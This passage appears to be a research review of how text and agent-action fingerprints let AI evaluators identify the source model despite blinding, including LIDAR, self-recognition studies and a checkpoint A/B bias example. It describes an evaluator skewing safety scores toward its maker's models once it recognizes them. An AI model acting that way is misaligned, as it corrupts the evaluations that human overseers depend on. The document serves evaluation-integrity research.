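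Training on another model's answers passes on some of its style. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. When the researchers instead trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. A model's fingerprint thus depends partly on its training data, and models from different makers can sound alike.

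Light fine-tuning leaves a weaker trace. Modarres and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of changing the whole model, to teach a Llama model and a Qwen model mathematics from 1,200 examples. They applied the add-on at seven strengths, from 5% to 100%. A classifier that used only wording could tell the adapted model from the original an average of 60.2% of the time for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen. It could barely distinguish neighboring strengths for Llama (51.5%) and did only slightly better for Qwen (56.5%).

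Even the order of the training examples can leave a trace. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model on the same data in different orders. Their classifier picked the right copy 40.3% of the time, when chance was 33.3%.

None of these experiments compared a model before and after safety training, which is the difference between checkpoints A and B in the earlier example. The nearest cases are the two DeepSeek releases and the LoRA add-ons, which suggest that a classifier might be right for 60% to 70% of single answers. If an evaluator told A from B as accurately as the classifier told the DeepSeek releases apart (66.7%), the example's half-point discount would add (2 × 0.667 − 1) × 0.5, or about 0.17 points, to B's apparent advantage, which is a third of the gap between the checkpoints.

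The true figure could be much higher or lower. Sun and colleagues' classifiers could tell a Qwen model from the version without instruction training 96.8% of the time, so a heavier round of training might make B easy to recognize. But those classifiers learned from labeled answers, and an evaluator has usually seen none from an unreleased checkpoint, so it would have to guess how safety training changes a model's style.

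An evaluator can also combine weak cues from single answers when it knows that many answers have the same source. Suppose it makes a separate guess for each of 25 answers from one checkpoint, and each guess has a two-thirds chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the majority of the guesses will be right about 96% of the time. An auditing agent that talks to one target for 30 turns is in roughly this position, but its errors within one conversation would probably be related, so it would gain less.

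### Answers that name their maker

Sometimes an answer contains the name of the model or its maker. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, invalidates votes when the answers reveal which models wrote them, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025).

But the name a model gives may be wrong. In a 2026 test of 102 models with simple prompts such as "What is your name?", 38 identified themselves as a different model at least once. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named another company as their developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test whether models keep to their own identity, and found that false claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

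Models from those three companies may be more reliable. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) named the correct family in 314 of 320 trials. So when a model identifies itself as Claude, that is evidence for Claude, but weaker evidence than it looks, because other models also identify themselves as Claude. If a Claude model does this 98% of the time and the only other candidate does it 20% of the time, the evidence favors Claude by about 5:1.

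Models probably make these false claims partly because they train on text written by or about better-known assistants. Such training also passes on style, so a model may both sound like ChatGPT and claim to be ChatGPT. An evaluator that treated these as two independent cues would be too confident in the wrong answer. The mistake could still affect the score, because an evaluator that favors ChatGPT may also favor any model it mistakes for ChatGPT.

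An auditing agent may identify a model more reliably by asking it simple, unrelated questions than by asking its name. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers to questions such as "Name a color". Most models give the same few answers, but a model that gives an unusual one tends to repeat it. Of 96 online services tested this way, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer.

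### From a fingerprint to a biased score

The closest link between fingerprints and verdicts comes from EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which a judge gets a video clip and two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it, then predicts which description a human preferred. The judge isn't told which systems wrote them. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Style over Substance* that a simple classifier based on word frequencies identified which of seven possible sources a description came from 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance.

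They then tried to predict the human preferences from the names of the two sources, without the descriptions or the video. This scored 65.5 on a measure similar to accuracy, while 7-billion-parameter judges trained on the task scored about 67. The sources' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, so a judge could do well just by favoring the source that usually won. Giving the judges more of the video, or the audio, made no detectable difference.

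This could mean only that some systems write better descriptions, so Yang and colleagues looked at the 552 pairs in which the human preferred the description from the source that usually lost. The trained judges chose the usual winner in 63% to 80% of these pairs, depending on the judge. This suggests they relied on something associated with the source instead of checking the descriptions against the clip. But only one person labeled each pair, so in some of these cases the judge may have been right and the human wrong.

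The result also doesn't show that the judges identified which system wrote each answer. A judge that likes long, vivid descriptions will favor whichever system writes them, even without knowing which system it is, so hiding the source can't prevent this bias.

Image models can also be identified from their output. *When Anonymity Breaks* studied anonymous leaderboards where people vote for the better of two AI-generated images. Across 150,000 images from 22 models, each model's images formed a distinct cluster. The researchers could use these clusters, which voters don't have, to identify an image's source with high accuracy.

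A classifier's accuracy shows that a text contains information about its source, but a classifier is trained on labeled examples for that one task, while an AI evaluator usually has no examples and is doing something else. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested both a small trained classifier and LLMs without examples on anonymized political analyses by four commercial models. GPT-5.2, for instance, kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated". The classifier scored 0.978 out of 1 on analyses of new statements, even with unknown models added as a fifth option. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance at naming the source, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70.4% of the time. But even Claude was given a list of candidates and asked to choose one, and a judge that is only scoring answers gets neither the list nor the request.

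## Model fingerprints in the actions of agents

A log reviewer can see what an agent did as well as what it wrote. Even if a tester deletes every sentence the agent wrote, the remaining list of actions, such as searching, reading a file, editing and running tests, may identify the model, because models often approach the same task differently.

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, describe a programming task that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both completed in all five attempts, using the same harness. Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs per attempt, while Sol averaged 15.0 actions and 3.4 test runs. Sol made all its edits with short Python scripts, which Opus 5 never used for editing. Anyone who knew these habits could match the runs to the models by counting the actions, test runs and scripted edits in each.

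### How LIDAR identifies the model behind an agent

LIDAR is a method for checking whether a remote service is running the model it advertises. Wang, Xie and colleagues built it around three small programming tasks (*Who Is Behind the Harness?*, 2026). Each task has an ordinary version, A, and a version B that changes one thing.

- **VERIFY:** The agent has to fix a function that mishandles text consisting only of spaces. In version A, it decides for itself whether to test the fix. In version B, the prompt tells it to run the tests and report the result.
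- **RECOVER:** The agent has to run the tests, fix a bug and confirm that the tests pass. In version B, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and the agent can safely try again.
- **RESOLVE:** The agent has to make a function convert usernames to lowercase, without changing the tests. In version B, one of the tests wrongly requires the function to keep capital letters.

The agent does each version in a fresh session, so a complete sample has six trajectories. LIDAR records the behavior in both versions, not just the change between them, because an agent that always tests and one that never tests would both show no change.

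Software then translates each harness's tool calls into common categories and turns the six trajectories into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe behavior in a particular version, such as whether the agent looked for the cause of the temporary error or just tried again. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations across the six trajectories. LIDAR leaves out model names, running times and raw file paths, but 58 of the numbers are based on what the agent wrote, such as whether it announced a plan to test.

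To build reference profiles, Wang and colleagues collected 15 labeled samples from each model in each harness. With 24 models, that is 2,160 runs per harness. LIDAR compares a new sample with every reference sample and gives less weight to features that vary a lot between runs of the same model. If *dᵢ* is the resulting distance to a model's reference sample *i*, and the model has *n* reference samples, the model's score is

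log[(1/*n*) Σ exp(−*dᵢ*² / 2*t*)]

where *t* controls how quickly a match loses value with distance (Wang and colleagues used *t* = 4). LIDAR names the model with the highest score. Before measuring the distances, it also moves each reference sample three quarters of the way toward its model's average, so that one odd run has less influence.

The 24 models came from eight families and included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3. When every sample came from a model with a reference profile, LIDAR identified the correct model 91.39% to 98.89% of the time, depending on the harness. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The best of three older fingerprinting methods, which rely mostly on text, was right 67% to 81% of the time.

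In a harder test, Wang and colleagues registered only 16 of the models and allowed LIDAR to output "unknown". They used four of the remaining eight models to tune this option and the other four to test it.

| Harness | Accuracy, all 24 models known | Registered models named correctly | Unregistered models wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% | 80.4% |
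| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% | 79.6% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% | 80.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for naming registered models and one for rejecting unregistered ones. For OpenCode, these rates were 75.8% and 85.0%, which average 80.4%. Allowing LIDAR to answer "unknown" meant that it failed to name the right model for more than a quarter of the samples from registered models, on average.

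LIDAR can also tell apart successive versions of a model. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test with three GLM models (5.1, 5.2 and 5.3) and three Qwen models, and LIDAR was right 100% of the time in OpenCode and 97.2% in mini-swe-agent. Checkpoints A and B from the earlier example probably differ less than two public releases do, so LIDAR may be less accurate on them.

Many habits together identified the models. In OpenCode, 25 groups of related features typically accounted for 80% of the evidence behind a correct match. Of the three tasks, leaving out RESOLVE lowered average accuracy the most, from 95.1% to 88.2%. The cue here is whether an agent follows its instructions when a faulty test rewards it for doing otherwise. A safety tester may well want to score this behavior, as with the refusals in the A/B example.

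### Telltale pairs of actions

LIDAR sets its own tasks, but ordinary benchmark records also contain fingerprints. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) used public records of ten agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. A classifier identified the right agent for 85.7% of new trajectories, compared with 11.1% by chance. Its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when all the test trajectories came from tasks outside its training data, so it had not simply memorized what each agent did on each task.

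Oderinwale also looked for pairs of consecutive actions that one agent uses unusually often:

| Model | Harness | Pair of actions | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DARS | Search, then create a file | 31.6× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Moatless | Edit, then submit | 15.7× |
| Claude 3.5 | Agentless | Test, then test again | 12.5× |
| Claude 3.7 | SWE-agent | Create a file, then test | 9.7× |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | SWE-agent | Create a file, then test | 6.0× |
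| Claude 4 | SWE-agent | Read a file, then read another | 5.0× |

The first three agents each ran in a harness that no other agent in the study used, so their pairs may reflect the harness more than the model. Agentless, for example, takes the model through a fixed procedure that averaged 13 steps whether or not the model fixed the bug. The 85.7% therefore partly measures how well the classifier recognizes harnesses. Some models in the same harness were hard to tell apart. The classifier often confused GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, and both overused the same pair of actions, creating a file and then editing it.

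SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on Claude 3.7's trajectories, and the two models have the same telltale pair. Oderinwale compared agents' overall mix of actions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. SWE-agent-LM-32B and Claude 3.7 were 0.25 apart, closer than any other two agents. Different generations of the same model family were 0.518 apart.

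An experiment in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) suggests that the training causes this resemblance. After fine-tuning on just 200 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a Qwen model's similarity to Claude in tool use rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell by 0.05. By a second measure, however, the Qwen model became more similar to both, by 0.23 for Claude and 0.20 for DeepSeek R1, so the result depends somewhat on the measure. Even so, an evaluator might mistake a student model for its teacher, as with writing style.

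### Eight numbers from 143,209 trajectories

Badertdinov and Golubev carried out a much larger study, with 143,209 trajectories from 125 agent configurations. They call each configuration an agent stack, which consists of the model, its harness, its reasoning effort and other settings. A program sorted every tool call into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing.

The main test used only eight numbers to describe each of 111 stacks. Four cover how much the agent explored, read files, edited code and ran tests. The others measure how varied its actions were, how often it switched between kinds of action, whether it reviewed its changes after the last edit, and whether it finished without a passing test. The eight numbers exclude whether the agent solved the task, how many tokens it used and what its tools were called.

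The tasks came from 413 software projects. Badertdinov and Golubev split the projects into two halves, made a profile of each stack from each half, and compared each profile with those from the other half. The closest profile belonged to the same stack 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. The same stack was among the three closest 96.8% of the time.

Badertdinov and Golubev warn that this test does not fully control for differences in the tasks each stack attempted. If a new model had attempted only recent tasks, and those happened to need more searching, both halves of its profile would show a lot of searching. The match would then reflect the choice of tasks as well as the model's habits. A smaller test, in which 16 stacks all worked on the same 111 tasks in five programming languages, partly addresses this problem. Profiles from some of the languages identified the right stack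 in the others 90.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, but this fell to 56.3% on the worst split of the languages.

These are also averages over many runs. Each of the 111 stacks had about 1,200 trajectories, so each half of a profile is based on roughly 600. A reviewer with a single transcript has far less evidence.

The profiles do not simply reflect how good each agent is, and equal scores do little to hide which model is which. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of stacks that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of these pairs, the two stacks clearly differed on at least three of six measures of how they worked. Less than 1% of comparisons between two sets of runs from the same stack showed such a difference.

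### Model effects and harness effects

An evaluator can learn about a model from an agent's actions by recognizing the harness, which may point to a maker, or by recognizing how the model behaves within the harness. Researchers can separate the two only by running the same models in several harnesses.

Harnesses strongly influence behavior. According to Badertdinov and Golubev, Claude Opus 4.7 used the built-in editing tool for 92.4% of its edits in Claude Code, but for only 37.0% in a generic harness. Oderinwale made one comparison of the same model in two harnesses and measured a distance of 0.533 between them, slightly more than the distance between different generations of a model family.

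Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on the same 50 tasks. In OpenHands, the agent accepted a plausible but wrong solution on six tasks with Qwen and eight with MiniMax, but this never happened in the other two harnesses. The sample is small, but a reviewer could easily blame the model for a failure caused by the harness.

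Many high accuracy figures for agents reflect both the model and its harness. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a score of 97.2% for recognizing five coding products from the code changes they submitted. But a product such as Claude Code combines a model with a harness, so the result doesn't show that the classifier could recognize the model alone.

If a tester runs every system in the same harness, the harness no longer helps distinguish the candidates. The model's choices remain visible, because the harness determines only which actions are available, and the model still selects which to take and when. When Badertdinov and Golubev limited their test to the 107 stacks that used the generic harness, accuracy was 85.5%, about the same as before.

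The best evidence on how the two effects combine comes from agents that browse the web. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses of such agents. In one part of the study, they ran six models in two harnesses and trained classifiers to identify the model. The scores below are F1, which penalizes both missed and false identifications. Random guessing would score about 0.17.

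| Classifier's training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same harness as in the test | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| The other harness only | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Both harnesses | 0.74 to 0.81 |

A classifier that had learned how each model behaves in one harness was thus useless in the other, even though the models were the same. Changing the task had a similar but weaker effect. With all 14 models in the study, a classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions scored 0.79 on new questions from that set, but only 0.41 on a different set.

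The nearest figures on the relative size of model and harness effects concern ability. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimates that models account for 81% of the variation in coding agents' ability, harnesses for 14%, and particular pairings of the two for 5%. The estimate comes from a subset of runs in which every model ran in at least two harnesses and every harness had at least two models. The shares may be quite different for working habits, where harnesses seem to matter more.

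An agent's settings can also leave a trace. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed its changes after its last edit in 12.7% of runs on the lowest reasoning-effort setting that Badertdinov and Golubev tested, and in 66.8% on the highest. If a tester ran checkpoint A on that lowest setting and B on the highest, and both otherwise behaved like Opus 4.8, a single such review would favor B by a little over 5:1, even if safety training had changed nothing.

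### What an AI evaluator lacks

Like the text classifiers, LIDAR has labeled examples, which an evaluator usually lacks. Its examples also come from the same harness as the new sample. It uses tasks chosen to bring out differences between models, whereas a log reviewer gets whatever tasks the tester picked, often with only one transcript from each. Short transcripts are especially uninformative. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifiers, which were also trained on labeled examples, scored 0.27 after 10 browser events and 0.72 after 100.

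A reviewer may not notice the patterns. Oderinwale asked six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, whether trajectories matched descriptions of patterns, such as one kind of action following another. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.28. The correct answers came from an exact search program, so a looser reading of a description would have lost points, but the scores are still very low. An AI evaluator that can run code could do better by using a program to count actions.

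Testers might also accidentally give the evaluator labeled examples, for instance a few graded transcripts with the systems' names on them. A specialized classifier may need only a few examples. *AgenTag* (2026) describes one that learns to recognize a new coding agent from a handful of labeled code changes, without retraining.

An auditing agent is closer to LIDAR's position because it decides what to ask. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) shows how much choosing the questions can help identify a model. The researchers asked agents to copy strings with awkward features, such as an invisible character, into a tool call. Some models garbled the string and got an error message. Llama 3 8B then tended to cut the string short and fail again, while Llama 3 70B more often corrected the formatting.

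With the first error alone, accuracy in telling these two models apart was 50%, the same as guessing. With the sequence of repairs, it was 93%. Across six models, most of them small or old by current standards, the method was right 65.2% of the time after one string, 92.8% after ten and 96.0% after 50, even though system prompts told the other five models to claim to be GPT-4o.

Conversation without tools can also be enough to identify a model. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy in naming the model family and size behind a conversation.

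An auditor such as Petri's doesn't try to identify its target, but some of its questions may reveal the target's identity anyway. For example, a scenario that tests how the target handles conflicting instructions has much in common with RESOLVE. But the auditor would have no labeled runs to compare the answers with, so it would have to rely on what it had learned in training about how different models behave.

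## Whether AI evaluators themselves recognize the source

Researchers test whether AI evaluators can recognize these fingerprints without special training by showing a model a text and asking who wrote it. In a study from October 2025, ten leading models did no better than chance. By November 2026, the best models could almost always name the company behind an answer if it was Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

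### Three questions about authorship

These experiments test different abilities. "Did I write this?" tests self-recognition, "Which of these models wrote this?" tests source attribution, and "Did a machine write this?" tests machine-text detection. If Claude judges answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini, machine-text detection doesn't help it tell them apart, because a machine wrote all of them. Self-recognition would let it pick out Claude's answers but not separate GPT's from Gemini's. In the example of checkpoints A and B, the developer's flagship model wrote none of the 200 transcripts, so the right answer to "Did I write this?" is always no.

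A judge model normally reads each answer in a new session, so it can't recognize its own answers by remembering that it wrote them, even if it produced them a minute earlier. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, therefore treats self-recognition as spotting regular patterns. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may also check words against its own earlier internal activity to tell whether it intended to write them. But that activity belongs to the conversation in which the model wrote the words, so it presumably can't help a judge that reads them in a new session.

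### Two studies from 2024 that disagreed

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognize their own summaries of news articles. Each model was shown two summaries of the same article, one of its own and one by another model or a person, and asked which it had written. Each pair was shown twice, with the order swapped, because models often favor whatever is in a particular position. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, so part of GPT-4's score comes from detecting machine text rather than recognizing its own. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of either GPT model.

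The models did worse when they were shown one summary at a time, which is how many judges work. GPT-4 rarely labeled a summary as its own, and its average confidence that it was the author stayed below 20% for summaries from every source, including its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 labeled nearly every summary as their own.

Panickssery and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both exceeded 90% accuracy, so the summaries contained patterns that the models had not been using before. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This finding is the main reason researchers who study biased AI judges became interested in self-recognition.

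Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion. They adapted the security questions a bank might use to check a customer's identity. Each of ten models wrote 500 questions whose answers were supposed to help it recognize itself. All ten then answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose. After removing answers that named a model or company, the researchers asked each model to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

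When Davidson and colleagues asked models which of two answers was their own, some picked correctly more than half the time, but others did so much less than half the time. Weaker models consistently picked the answers of stronger ones, while stronger models picked their own. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred, without mentioning authorship, so the models seemed to be choosing the best answer regardless of who wrote it.

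Summary quality might also explain part of GPT-4's 73.5%. Human raters preferred its summaries 57% of the time over GPT-3.5's and 63% over Llama 2's, so a model that picked the better summary would often have picked GPT-4's.

Some models did recognize their own answers more than 90% of the time on a few security questions. These answers often had a distinctive opening, contained a refusal, or used unusual formatting. Llama 3 70B, for example, tended to compliment the user or express excitement about the question. But a question that worked for one model often failed for others, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

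### Ten models that nearly always guessed GPT or Claude

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the disagreement by testing ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and biodiversity. Every model then judged all the texts.

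The first task was a yes/no question, "Did you generate this text?" Only a tenth of the texts were the model's own, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The ten models did worse, averaging 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed most of the long texts as its own. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from claiming all of them.

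In the other task, the models chose each text's author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time for both short and long texts, where chance was 10%. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Telling the models in advance that one of the ten had written the text made little difference.

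The models' written reasoning helps explain these guesses. The models often described GPT and Claude, and sometimes Gemini, as the top models and credited them with any text that seemed well written. This resembles the preference for the "best" answer that Davidson and colleagues found. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of the pattern "not merely X but Y", but the text was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

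GPT-5 also dismissed its own name on the list as fake, because it had no information about a model by that name. In the yes/no task it leaned toward "no" because it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it noticed nothing, since it may have suspected the text was its own and chosen "no" as the more modest answer.

### Political analyses without the authors' names

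Dietrich tested attribution on a narrower kind of text, the analyses of political statements produced by an AI system in which several models see one another's work. Hiding names in the prompts was supposed to keep the models from favoring each other, and Dietrich tested whether the text still revealed which model wrote it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analyzed 55 statements five times, with the same instructions. One statement was that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without eliminating many jobs. Dietrich set aside ten statements as a source of examples, which left 45, or 900 analyses, for the test. An AI evaluator then read one analysis at a time and chose which of the four models had written it.

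Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 70.4% without examples, compared with 25% by chance, depended heavily on the author:

| Author | Analyses that Claude attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% |
| Mistral Large | 43.6% |

Dietrich takes the 79.1% as tentative evidence of self-recognition. But Claude recognized Gemini more often than itself, so some models may just have been more distinctive on this task.

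When the prompt also contained 40 labeled analyses, ten from each model, Claude's accuracy rose to 99.6%, and its mistakes fell from more than 260 in 900 analyses to about four.

Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the four models that wrote the analyses, scored between 20% and 24% without examples. That test covered only about 200 analyses of ten statements, so the margin of error is at least six percentage points either way, and Llama might have had a slight ability that the test couldn't detect. The 40 examples raised its accuracy to 38.7% or 47.3% (the paper gives both figures). The improvement was uneven, and Llama still recognized only 15.1% of GPT-5.2's analyses and 4.9% of Gemini's.

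All the texts were political analyses, so these figures may not carry over to other material, such as coding transcripts. Dietrich also used a setting that made the models' wording fairly predictable, and more varied wording might be harder to attribute. But some prompts in a safety test may bring out a model's most recognizable behavior. Five of the 55 statements began with an insult to the AI, followed by a question, and Claude was the only model that responded by analyzing the insult's rhetoric.

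### One text and no list of candidates

In all these attribution tests, the researchers gave the evaluator a list of names. In *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026), the evaluator saw a single text, with no list or writing samples, and had to say which company's model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon were also nearly perfect on these three companies.

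This result supersedes earlier findings that models cannot recognize a source, at least for the strongest evaluators and the best-known makers. Like earlier models, OpenAI's Sol and a DeepSeek model still tended to answer "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" by default. The evaluators also attributed some new open-weight models to Anthropic or OpenAI, which fits reports that the developers of those models trained them on the two companies' outputs.

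For a comparison between makers, 98% accuracy in identifying the source is almost as bad as no blind. Suppose a competitor's model replaced checkpoint A, and the evaluator subtracted half a point from the harm score of any transcript it attributed to its own maker. If it attributed 98% of the transcripts correctly, B's apparent advantage would grow by (2 × 0.98 − 1) × 0.5, or 0.48 points. This is close to a worst case, because the evaluators in the experiment were trying to name the source, which judges don't usually do.

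Identifying the company that made both A and B doesn't help an evaluator tell them apart. Identifying the exact model is harder. *Frontier models need only one text* found that success depends on how long the model has been public, and an unreleased checkpoint has not been public at all.

### Why the results differ

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models from five families to identify which family had written answers to mathematics problems, coding tasks, news summaries, conversations and questions about values. Accuracy was 33.8% when the model that wrote the answer was released before the evaluator's knowledge cutoff and 14.9% when it was released later, which is no better than guessing among five families. An evaluator thus seems to need earlier exposure to a model's writing, or to writing about the model, to identify that model.

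The table compares this study with the other tests of source attribution:

| Study | Evaluator | Candidates listed | Labeled examples | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Ten models from 2025 | 10 models | 0 | 10% to 11% | 10% |
| Choi and colleagues | Models from 2024 and 2025 | Model families | 0 | 14.9% or 33.8% | About 20% |
| Dietrich | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 models | 0 | 20% to 24% | 25% |
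| Dietrich | Llama 3.3 70B | 4 models | 40 | 38.7% or 47.3% | 25% |
| Dietrich | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 models | 0 | 70.4% | 25% |
| Dietrich | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 models | 40 | 99.6% | 25% |
| *Frontier models need only one text* | Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0 | 98% (company only) | Not fixed |

A list of candidates can't be the main reason some evaluators succeed. Bai and colleagues supplied one and their evaluators performed at chance, while Opus 5.5 did very well without one. A short list probably does help a weaker evaluator, because it rules out most wrong answers. Dietrich did not run the test without the list, so we can't tell how much of Claude's 70.4% depended on it.

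The evaluator's age seems to matter much more. Newer models have been trained on more AI-written text and more information about the makers' earlier models, and they reason better. Accuracy in *Frontier models need only one text* depended on both reasoning effort and exposure during training, and Choi and colleagues found that reasoning models were somewhat better at identifying other model families.

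The effect of the type of text is harder to assess because the studies also used different evaluators. Political analyses give a model more room for stock phrases than news summaries do, because the article supplies most of a summary's content. In Choi and colleagues' study, evaluators from other model families recognized GPT models mainly by their style and reasoning, but Claude's expressed preferences were an unusually strong clue. Safety tests often ask about values, so they may be especially bad at hiding Claude's identity.

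High accuracy on a model's own family can also be misleading, because an evaluator that always named its own family would identify all of that family's answers. Many of Choi and colleagues' evaluators identified more than 90% of the answers from their own family. F1, which also penalizes attributing other families' answers to the evaluator's own, was only 0.37 for GPT models identifying their own family in mathematics. With five equally common families, always answering "GPT" would have scored 0.33.

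Machine-text detection has improved in a similar way, though it is weaker evidence because it doesn't involve telling one model from another. The blogger n8programs, in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, gave a series of models the same 100 passages, half by humans and half by AI, and allowed only a one-word answer. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, Claude Opus 4 69%, and the leading models of early 2026 more than 90%. Since the passages stayed the same, the evaluators must account for the change. (Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detection, suggested the experiment and supplied the computing credits.)

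### Labeled examples in the evaluator's context

Labeled examples can partly make up for a lack of exposure in training. When n8programs added four labeled human passages and four labeled AI passages to the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. On a harder set of passages, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9% without examples. With eight examples of each kind, the gap narrowed, and they scored 96.2% and 93.8%.

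*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) reports that examples also help with larger sets of possible authors, but its tests with and without writing samples used different authors, so the results are not directly comparable. Accuracy varied by up to 36.6 percentage points depending on the evaluator and by up to 16.6 depending on the wording of the request. The difference between evaluators fits Dietrich's results, in which the same 40 examples made Claude almost perfect but left Llama wrong more than half the time.

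A blinded evaluator would have labeled examples to compare against if its prompt included a few graded transcripts with the systems' names on them. An agent would also have them if it reviewed last month's runs with the names visible and then started on this month's blinded runs in the same session.

This matters most for unreleased models. An evaluator can't have learned checkpoint B's style in training, but it could learn it from ten transcripts labeled "B" in its prompt. None of these studies tested two checkpoints of one model, and the differences between them might be too small to learn from so few examples. Still, a tester who relies on the evaluator not knowing a checkpoint should keep labeled transcripts from that checkpoint out of the prompt.

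Unnamed examples can also help an evaluator recognize a source. *AwarenessBench* shows a model two texts labeled only "Entity 1" and "Entity 2", one by a human and one by the model itself. In separate questions, the model has to say which entity it is and which entity wrote each of two new texts. A model could match the new texts to the right entities without realizing that it is one of them. Similarly, an evaluator could sort transcripts into two consistent groups without knowing which group came from the system with safety training. It could then identify the groups from a stray file name.

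### Recognizing how a model was trained

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters write and judge stories, and found that sharing a model family with the author did not help a judge recognize the author's character. A related case is a developer using its flagship model to judge its own checkpoints. The developer might reasonably worry that the shared origin gives the judge inside knowledge, since models predict their own behavior better than other models can.

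Of these studies, this one comes closest to the A/B example, where the evaluator would have to recognize the effects of a round of training in a closely related model. It gives some reason to think that the developer's own model is no better at this than an outsider's. But character in stories is quite different from caution in answers to dangerous requests, and safety training may leave more obvious signs, such as refusals.

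### Reactions without a stated guess

All the evidence so far comes from asking models for an answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) instead measured the entropy of models' predictions, which doesn't require asking them anything. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are, so it is low when a few tokens are much more likely than the rest. Models trained to be assistants had lower entropy after reading their own text than after reading another model's.

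The difference remained when the researchers told every model to write as a pirate or as a scientist, so it doesn't depend on the usual assistant style. It was smaller when a model wrote in one persona and read in another. The researchers suggest that entropy is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability and when that kind of text is more familiar from training.

A model can therefore process its own text differently even if it answers "no" when asked whether it wrote it. This may or may not change the score it gives, since low entropy means only that the model finds the text predictable, which doesn't require knowing who wrote it. But if a tester asks the evaluator to guess the source and its guesses are no better than chance, that rules out only recognition the evaluator is able and willing to report.

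## What training teaches an evaluator about models, makers and hoped-for results

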